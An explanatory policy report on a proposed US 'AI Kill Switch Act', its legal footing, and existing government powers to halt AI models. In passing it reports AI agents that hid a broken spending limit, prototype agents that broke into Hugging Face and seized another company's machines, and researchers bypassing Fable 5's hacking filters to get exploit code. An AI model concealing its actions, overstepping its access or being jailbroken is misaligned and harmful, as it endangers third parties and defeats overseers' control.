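A closer precedent comes from a 1977 coal mining law, which lets the Secretary of the Interior order a surface mine to stop work immediately, without a prior hearing. Mining companies in Virginia challenged the law, but in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld these orders because officials sometimes have to move quickly to protect public health and safety. The Court also let the Secretary take up to five days to answer a company's request for temporary relief, a limit that a lower court had wanted to cut to 24 hours. The AI bill gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the same five days.

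But the U.S. Supreme Court also relied on two protections in the mining law. The law's criteria for a shutdown were objective and specific enough to reduce the risk of mistakes, and mine operators got a prompt hearing afterwards. According to *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, an order requires an "imminent danger" to the public or a risk of significant, imminent environmental harm. The government must then hold a public hearing at or near the mine within 30 days.

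The AI bill has neither protection in the same form. DHS could act on an incident that put nobody in danger, and the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario loosely. The company could file a written petition and go to court, but it would get no hearing on the order unless DHS also tried to fine it.

A challenge to the emergency order power as a whole would probably fail, because the government could point to many situations that would justify immediate action. A company would have a better chance of overturning a particular order, especially a long-lasting one that followed a harmless incident. Adding a hearing within 30 days would make the power much easier to defend and would barely slow DHS down.

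Mark and Scher raise two more claims a company might make. It could argue that the government singled it out by ordering its model shut down while letting a rival's keep running after a similar incident. Courts rarely accept this argument, but DHS would be wise to document its reasons, especially because some critics fear political misuse of the power. The company could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause for the money it had invested in the model, though Mark and Scher leave open whether that claim would succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide a similar claim in the mining case because the companies had challenged the law in general, not its effect on a particular property. The AI bill provides no compensation, even for a mistaken order.

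### Free speech

Companies and users could also argue that a shutdown violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. They think it probably does protect text that people produce with a model, as it protects other speech made with a tool. The Supreme Court had not ruled on either question when they wrote. In their view, the strongest claim would concern users who could no longer write with the model, although users who could easily switch to another would have lost less.

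How strictly a court would judge the order would depend largely on why DHS issued it. The payment agents broke a spending limit and hid it, and DHS would have the same reason to stop them whatever they wrote. Courts are more lenient toward restrictions that do not depend on the content of speech. For these, the government has to show that the restriction is substantially related to an important interest, and Mark and Scher expect preventing serious AI risks to meet that test.

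An order restricting what a model could write about would face a stricter test. If DHS told a company to stop its model from discussing certain viruses, DHS would have to show that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government sometimes wins such cases when national security is at stake. Mark and Scher doubt that every court would accept an abstract risk of losing control of AI as a compelling interest, but they think a model's help with biological weapons would be easier to prove. The bill might help the government here, because DHS would have to find that an incident had already happened.

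Courts are also suspicious of prior restraints, which are official orders that stop speech in advance. Mark and Scher would treat limits on access to a model as an administrative prior restraint, a category that includes licensing schemes. Unless a scheme is content-neutral, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The bill provides access to a court and sets a short deadline for reconsideration. Its standards are less clear because it does not define an unintended goal, and it does not specify who has the burden of proof. It also treats the Secretary's silence as a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with requiring the government to justify refusals.

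Free-speech law is unlikely to prevent DHS from stopping an AI agent that is attacking a bank. It could limit an indefinite shutdown of a general-purpose chatbot, particularly if DHS could have solved the problem by suspending a few accounts or disabling one tool.

### CISA's staff and expertise

CISA would have to investigate the incident, verify compliance and help answer the company's petition within days. It has lost many of the people who might do this work. Defense One (2025) reported that the administration's proposed budget for the 2026 fiscal year would cut the agency from 3,292 employees to 2,324 and its operational funding from $2.38 billion to $1.96 billion. Utility Dive counted at least 998 employees who quit, were laid off or transferred in the first year of the Trump administration. Those departures would leave about 2,300 employees before any new hires, close to the number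 in the proposed budget.

CISA's leaders have changed their view of whether the agency has enough staff. A year into the administration, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, said "we have the staff that we need". His successor, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people to fill gaps (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how staffing cuts had affected CISA's ability to do its job. In September, about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Andersen said he was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff.

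The shortage of AI expertise may matter more than the headcount. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that many of the remaining employees were experienced. They would know how to investigate a break-in like the Hugging Face intrusion. But judging whether a model had concealed an intention, or whether a developer had stopped every copy, would require people who understand how companies train and run frontier models.

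CISA might need only a few dozen specialists for this work, some of them on call at night, because the bill would cover only a few companies and emergency orders should be rare. But CISA would have to hire them away from companies that pay far more, and the bill provides no money for them and no special hiring powers. Understaffing would also favor CISA in petitions, because it would win by default if it missed the five-day deadline.

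## Powers the government already has to stop an AI model

The federal government has already taken two AI models off the market without the AI Kill Switch Act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Of the government's existing powers, export controls come closest to a shutdown order.

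### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

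Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived late that afternoon, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

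Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, not lawful US residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

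This kind of order is called an "is-informed" letter. Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

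Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models could reach such users.

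### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP).

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said this did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration.

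Those are Anthropic's own results. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government had made its own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this work. But Anthropic says the center's researchers had tested its old and new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the bypass alone was a weak reason for a worldwide ban.

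The government also had a concern closer to the purpose of export law. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Withdrawing those partners' access would have addressed that concern without affecting Fable 5.

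### How the restrictions ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks.

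Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

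The threat of another letter now gives the government influence over other developers too, which may treat its requests as orders if they believe the threat. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

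### Why the sponsors call it awkward

The sponsors' announcement complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The most basic difficulty is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might have been controlling:

- **The weights.** Export law covers these most easily, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix a flaw.
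- **Dangerous outputs.** Working attack code might count as controlled technology, but that would not obviously justify banning every other use of the model.
- **Access to the running model.** Commerce chose this option, and it has the weakest support in existing rules.

In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would make little sense if existing controls covered it. Commerce's best argument that they do is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument is unconvincing because BIS does not count it as an export when a foreign national in the United States receives a compiled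 program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Lutnick also applied the military intelligence rule to every foreign national, although the rule names particular countries. He left Americans free to use the models. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access.

An export order would be even less useful against a model that was out of control. OpenAI could have complied with such an order in July by barring foreign staff from its prototype, and the prototype's agents could have kept attacking Hugging Face.

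Members of both parties objected to the procedure. On 18 June, Lieu and three other House members, two of them Republicans, sent Lutnick a dozen questions in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

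Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so no court settled any of this. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, warned in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. A future challenge would be difficult because the 2018 law exempts export decisions from the statute normally used to sue federal agencies. The challenger would have to argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

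### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It is the basis for most US sanctions, and the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The President could try to use IEEPA to cut off a model's foreign customers.

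According to Harvard Law Review, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is an even weaker basis than export law for what Commerce did. An exception called the Berman Amendment stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and a company could argue that a model's answers qualify. IEEPA would also be of little use against an American company running a faulty model for American customers, because neither the threat nor the business is foreign. It might work better against a Chinese company selling access to its model in the United States. A 2019 order under IEEPA, designed for imports, already covers foreign technology that adversaries could exploit.

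The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct materials, services and facilities toward national defence and make companies accept government orders ahead of other work. The government could use it to claim a data centre's chips for a military project, and a model running on them would lose its computing power. But the developer could move the model to other chips, and nothing in the Act plainly allows the government to order a dangerous product switched off. The Act is more useful for getting information. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers report their largest training runs and safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

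### Directives to federal agencies

CISA issues emergency directives, which sound like the orders in the bill but apply only to federal civilian agencies. MeriTalk (2026) reported that in February 2026 CISA told those agencies to list certain Cisco networking systems by the end of one day and install updates by 5 p.m. the next. CyberScoop notes that companies also pay attention to these directives, and that agencies usually try to comply even though CISA cannot force them to.

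CISA could probably tell federal agencies to stop using a compromised model, but the developer could keep serving everyone else. The Pentagon has a similar power over its suppliers. Earlier in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label stopped contractors from using Anthropic's AI in military work. Anthropic lost business, but its models kept running.

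### Injunctions

A court can stop an American company from running a model if a regulator persuades a judge that the company is breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission can ask for a temporary restraining order against unfair or deceptive business practices, including ones that are about to happen. A judge can grant the order within hours. If a developer kept selling a model that it knew was emptying customers' bank accounts, the Commission would have a good case.

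The Justice Department can seek injunctions against some computer crimes, and it has used a court order as something close to a kill switch for software. In 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let it take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that had infected a very large number of computers and stolen banking details. The government's replacement servers then sent the program a command to stop running.

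However, the government knew that criminals were running Coreflood. Computer crime laws generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent breaks into a company against its developer's wishes. The Commission would have difficulty acting against an internal prototype that had no customers to deceive or treat unfairly. Injunctions would also not make developers prepare for a shutdown. But they do require a decision by a judge with no stake in the matter, while the bill would not involve such a judge until after an order had taken effect.

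### The "internet kill switch" bill of 2010

Congress has considered a bill like the AI Kill Switch Act before. In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman (independent), Susan Collins (Republican) and Tom Carper (Democrat) introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the President declare a cyber emergency when an attack on critical infrastructure was under way or imminent. A new centre in DHS could then have ordered the owners of the most important systems, such as power grids, to take emergency measures for 30 days at a time. Officials would have had to choose the least disruptive measures feasible.

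Critics called it an "internet kill switch", a phrase that did not appear in the bill. Lieberman reinforced the label by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed to be able to do the same. Civil liberties groups feared that an order to protect a network could cut off people's communications.

The sponsors answered, much as Lieu does now, that the President already had a cruder power, since a 1934 law allows the government to close communications facilities in wartime, and that their bill would create a more precise one. The argument became harder to make after Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet in January 2011. The sponsors added safeguards and renamed their bill the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, but neither version became law.

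### Shutting down mobile networks

DHS has a working procedure for shutting down mobile phone service. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials cut mobile service in several New York tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. The carriers and the government had no agreed process for this, so in 2006 they adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303. State homeland security officials or DHS can request a shutdown in a single tunnel or across a whole city. A DHS coordinating centre asks a set of questions to check that the request is justified, then passes it to the carriers. The centre also handles requests to restore service.

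The questions are secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked for the procedure in 2012 and then sued. The group was worried partly because San Francisco's transit agency had cut phone service in some stations in 2011 to hinder a protest, without using the DHS procedure. The table covers the main safeguards that critics of the two measures wanted.

| Safeguard | What happened | In the AI Kill Switch Act? |
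|---|---|---|
| A limit on how long emergency powers last | A Senate committee added a 120-day limit to the 2010 bill unless Congress agreed to more, but the bill died | No |
| Access to the courts | The 2011 version let companies challenge a decision to list their systems as critical, but it died too | Yes, after an order takes effect |
| A ban on shutting down the internet itself | The sponsors wrote one into the 2011 version | Not applicable |
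| Public criteria for a shutdown | An appeals court let DHS keep most of the mobile procedure secret in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case | Yes, in the list of covered incidents |
| A judge's approval before a shutdown | California passed this in 2013 for its own state and local officials | No |

California's law allows officials to cut service before getting a court order if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but they must apply for the order within six hours. Congress could use the same approach for AI models, with a longer deadline because the evidence would be more technical.

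### The European Commission's power

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for changes that make the model safer, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Act does not expressly apply that condition to a withdrawal, which has to be "necessary and appropriate".

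The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. Except in urgent cases, developers get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, and they can challenge its decision in the EU's courts. The law calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for Alder, the hypothetical developer with revenue of $36.5 billion, would be about $1.1 billion. The maximum fine under the American bill would take 55 days to reach that amount.

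The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission could act before an incident, for example on a worrying evaluation of a model like Fable 5. But its power applies to products on the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it elsewhere. The EU's AI Act also largely leaves out research on models before their release, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act could cover an unreleased prototype such as OpenAI's.

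### What the bill would add

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government its first power designed specifically to stop an AI model inside the United States. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model for all users. No existing federal power clearly allows that without a court order, and none requires companies to maintain a way to shut down their models.

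The bill would also replace a private letter with a published list of triggers, a report to Congress and judicial review in the D.C. Circuit. Those provisions answer several of the questions Lieu and his colleagues asked Lutnick. The lawmakers also asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift its restrictions. The bill would let a company ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but sets no criteria for lifting one.

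The bill leaves export law unchanged, so Commerce could still send another letter. Fable 5's vulnerability to hackers would probably not have been a covered incident, so even with the bill in force, officials would have had only export law to use. Even after a covered incident, they could use export law to avoid the bill's limits.

Congress could require the government to use the bill's procedure whenever it withdraws a model from the domestic market. But then officials could not act quickly on a warning like Amazon's unless Congress also let DHS act before an incident occurs.

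## Who supports and opposes a government shutdown power

Five advocacy groups, but no AI companies, endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act when Lieu and Moran introduced it. Opposition so far has come mostly from opinion articles, and from a Republican senator who wants only companies to control the off switch. President Trump said in April that AI agents should have a kill switch, and in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. He does not appear to have commented on the bill.

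People on both sides use "kill switch" to mean either a company's ability to stop its own model or the government's power to order the company to stop it. Few people oppose companies having this ability, and supporters of the bill sometimes cite evidence about it as if it applied to the government's power.

### The groups that endorsed the bill

The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu mistakenly lists "AI and National Security Lead" as a supporting organisation. It is the job title of Hamza Chaudhry, who gave the Future of Life Institute's statement. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) repeats the list with the same mistake.

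The groups agree on the bill but want different things from AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, makes a commercial argument. He thinks developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers in riskier industries. He compares the bill to a car's brakes, as Lieu did in August. If Beall is right, companies already have a good reason to build an off switch, and the law would matter mainly where customers can't judge whether a developer's switch works.

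Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law guarantees that a company can stop its most powerful system when it malfunctions or gets out of control. He does not claim that companies lack the ability, a claim that would be hard to reconcile with the shutdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard". His statement refers to a "credible risk of catastrophic harm" in the sponsors' announcement but to "serious risks" in the version his group published. Neither phrase matches the bill's test for issuing an order, although the group's summary of the bill describes that test correctly.

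ControlAI's US executive director, Connor Leahy, supports the bill as a first step and wants further action on the risk that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. ControlAI also supplied the text of 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a web page with a script for calling Congress. According to that page, the bill would make companies submit their systems for mandatory testing before release. The sponsors' summary lists no such duty, and Broadband Breakfast reported in November that Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing. Callers who rely on the page may think they are asking for a stricter law than the one before the House.

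Chaudhry makes the Future of Life Institute's case on national security grounds. He expects frontier systems to be able to run cyberattacks at machine speed, and soon to give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. The bill only partly addresses those dangers, because DHS usually could not act on criminal misuse until it had caused serious harm.

The institute also wants much more than the bill offers. In Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), published in April, Anthony Aguirre says that nobody should build highly superhuman AI and that software controls alone could not contain it. He wants off switches in the chips themselves, based on security features like those that let people shut down an iPhone remotely, and says the institute has built a prototype. Unlike an order to the developer, a hardware switch might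 stop a stolen copy of a model, as long as the thief used chips that had one. Aguirre does not specify who would control the chips.

### The charge that one donor is behind the campaign

The writer Jordan Schachtel argues that the bill's broad coalition is an illusion. According to Note's *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch*, a summary of his article, he traces much of the groups' money to Coefficient Giving, which he calls a primary funder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Schachtel concludes that one billionaire's money supports a "fake movement" and that established AI companies would benefit most.

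The funding claim covers three of the five groups, leaving out ControlAI and the AI Policy Network. It is doubtful for the Future of Life Institute, whose largest publicly known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. None of the groups appears to have replied to the article. Endorsements from groups that share a funder are less clearly independent, but shared funding has no bearing on whether the bill would work.

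Schachtel's argument about competition is weaker. He expects startups to struggle with the cost of compliance, but the bill would not apply to a startup until it took in $500 million a year from an AI system. His concern about the annual updates is stronger, because DHS could lower that figure. He also objects that companies would get no timely review by a judge, but they could ask the D.C. Circuit to pause an order the day they received it.

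Campaigners for AI regulation have made similar accusations against their opponents. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would keep advanced chips out of China. The similarities suggest the posts may have been coordinated, but they don't prove that anyone paid for them, and the posts concern a different bill from the AI Kill Switch Act.

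### What the polls measured

The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Their announcement reports that 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, support requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". It describes the poll as recent but doesn't give the date, sample size or question wording. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether the question mentioned drawbacks or opposing arguments, which usually reduce support for a safety measure.

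Even at face value, the 86% figure measures support for a duty on companies. Someone could want OpenAI to be able to stop a runaway model without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when it must. Leahy conflates the two when he says "Americans overwhelmingly support" giving the government this power. Pollsters could test that claim more fairly by asking about the government order itself and mentioning that it would take effect before a judge had reviewed it.

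Other polls measure concern about AI in general. Steinhauser told Giella that his group's survey just before the November election found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, and the group has a stake in the result. A September poll by Politico, which does not campaign for the bill, is more useful. It found that six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and that half wanted development to pause, according to Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

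These results do not show that people who are that worried would accept a government power to shut down AI models, though they might well. There appears to be no independent polling on H.R. 9917 or on an order from DHS.

Klaassen and Frazier are themselves uneasy about the proposals in Congress, because they think lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The first two criticisms are a little too harsh for H.R. 9917, which names the official and defines the systems covered. The third is fair, because quite minor events could count as a loss of control.

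### Whether an off switch would be a security flaw

CyberScoop's opinion article makes the most detailed case against the bill. It compares the off switch to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while guaranteeing the government a way to listen. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The article argues that any deliberate way into a system is a weakness that attackers will eventually find, and that banks, power grids and water systems will soon depend on AI agents.

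The comparison has problems, some of which the article concedes. The Clipper Chip threatened the privacy of messages, while an off switch threatens the availability of a service. The history also supports the argument less than it seems to, because the flaw that the computer scientist Matt Blaze reported in 1994 let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, and did not give outsiders access.

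Under the bill, DHS would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so the government would not get any technical access. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already cut off any customer.

The objection is much stronger for copies that run inside a customer's data centre. There the developer might have to add a remote connection or an expiring licence, and an attacker could use either one to shut down a bank's systems. Even for hosted models, a control that can stop everything at once is an attractive target. DHS could reduce some of this risk in its off-switch rule, for instance by requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown.

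A second article, the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), goes further, claiming in its headline that the switch would cause a disaster. It opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its human controllers, and it dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. Nobody has reported an AI locking out its developer that way. But about two weeks before the article appeared, OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of another company's machines, so the scenario is less remote than the article suggests.

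The International Center for Law & Economics reposted the same article as *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* and files it among its affiliates' work. The centre generally favours light regulation, so the repost is the closest thing to a statement on the bill from a free-market institute.

### Use against a company the government dislikes

The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is the main reason to fear political misuse. The Pentagon punished the company for refusing some military uses of its models, and the Commerce Department then forced its newest models offline. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic who read the Pentagon's message to every American company as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". The critic was writing about military contracts, not the bill, but a shutdown order would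 end a business more directly.

Trump has not dispelled that fear. In September he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Under the bill, a hostile administration would need a covered incident before it could act. That requirement might be easy to meet, because a large developer running millions of agents would probably have several minor incidents that fit the definition of a loss of control, and it would have to report them to DHS. The Secretary could then treat one company's report as an emergency and take no action on a rival's.

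The best reply is that the government can already do this kind of damage, under fewer rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's view that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The bill would at least require a finding, consultation with two other officials and a report to Congress. A company that thought the finding was a pretext could dispute in court whether the bill's listed triggers had been met, even if its constitutional claims failed.

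That reply is less convincing because the bill, as drafted, would leave export controls in place and add a power to stop a model for American users too. It would make an abusive shutdown easier to challenge, but also easier to order. Requiring a real risk of serious harm before DHS could act on a loss of control would remove the easiest pretext for one.

### Whether DHS is the right department

CyberScoop's article also faults Congress for acting before Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has finished its security standards for AI agents. It recommends waiting for those standards, then requiring red-teaming and stronger security and setting clear liability rules. The center has a reasonable claim to a bigger role, since its researchers have tested Anthropic's filters, while CISA has lost its chief AI officer and did not get early access to Mythos.

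CISA has an advantage because it responds to cyber incidents, and a serious loss of control may first look like an ordinary break-in, as it did to Hugging Face. Commerce would also be an awkward choice after June. It has an interest in promoting American technology abroad, and several members of Congress are still unhappy with how it handled Anthropic.

The Secretary would have to consult Commerce before issuing an order, so DHS could draw on the centre's expertise. But a phone call to the Commerce Secretary would probably satisfy that requirement. Congress could ask for a short written opinion from the centre with each order, or within a few days in an emergency. The opinion would also give the D.C. Circuit some technical evidence to review.

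### Foreign customers and Chinese competitors

Trump opposes limits on AI partly because he believes they would let China overtake the United States. In September he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. The concern about China is a weak argument against this bill, because the bill would not limit how fast a company trains new models or how powerful they can be, and an order would have to be proportionate to a particular incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the general argument the same month, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

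The risk of losing foreign customers is more serious. CyberScoop's article questions whether any foreign government would want to run American AI agents whose developers had to keep a remote off switch ready. European governments already worry that Washington could cut them off, and some are paying for alternatives. The June restrictions increased that worry, and Politico reported growing wariness abroad about US control over models used worldwide. A law with "kill switch" in its name would not help US diplomats counter such talk, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked them to do.

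Beall and CyberScoop's writer make opposite predictions about customers, and neither offers figures. Both could be right, because they are describing different kill switches. A bank in Frankfurt might welcome a developer's ability to stop a faulty agent but be alarmed that an American Cabinet secretary can order the developer to stop a working one.

The sponsors could answer that published triggers are better for foreigners than another surprise letter from the Commerce Department. Europeans have little ground to object to the principle, since the European Commission can already have a model withdrawn from the EU market. But the bill would do little for foreign customers such as the bank in Frankfurt. The developer would have to notify them of an order as far as possible, but only the developer would have the right to ask the Secretary to reconsider it. Congress could reassure allies with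 a small change requiring the Secretary to consider the harm to users abroad.

### Leaving the decision to companies

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require an off switch without giving the government any control over it. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that this was the only AI measure that seemed achievable in the near term. His proposal would also avoid most objections about political misuse and foreign trust.

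Company staff would also operate the switch under the Lieu and Moran bill. The two approaches differ only when a company and the Secretary disagree about whether to use it. A company might think an incident was trivial, or it might not want to lose tens of millions of dollars a day. If it refused to act, a law like Kennedy's would leave the government with the powers it has now.

This summer's events are the best argument for Kennedy's side. No company is known to have kept running a model after realising it was out of control. OpenAI shut its prototype down once it understood what the agents had done. The only known standoff between a developer and the government came in June, when officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and, by their account, Anthropic refused. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the flaw was minor. If so, the company's judgment was better than the officials'.

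Still, one summer is little evidence. OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June, so companies can also make the wrong decision in good faith. Companies will have more to lose from a shutdown as their models earn more, and Congress would take a large risk if it waited for the first refusal to learn how much damage one could do. A compromise would let the company act first and allow a government order only if the company refused or failed to stop the danger within a few hours, with an exception for very fast attacks.

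Some critics on the left doubt that Congress needs to create a new power. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) asks why Democrats should panic "when you could just use existing laws". It also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. The article criticizes calls for a slowdown in general, but H.R. 9917 would not impose one. Lieu answers that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". He has the stronger case on the off switch itself, since no existing federal law clearly requires a company to have one.

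### What AI companies have said

None of the five largest American developers appears to have taken a public position on H.R. 9917. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when the BBC asked them about it on 23 July. Google, Meta and Microsoft do not seem to have commented either.

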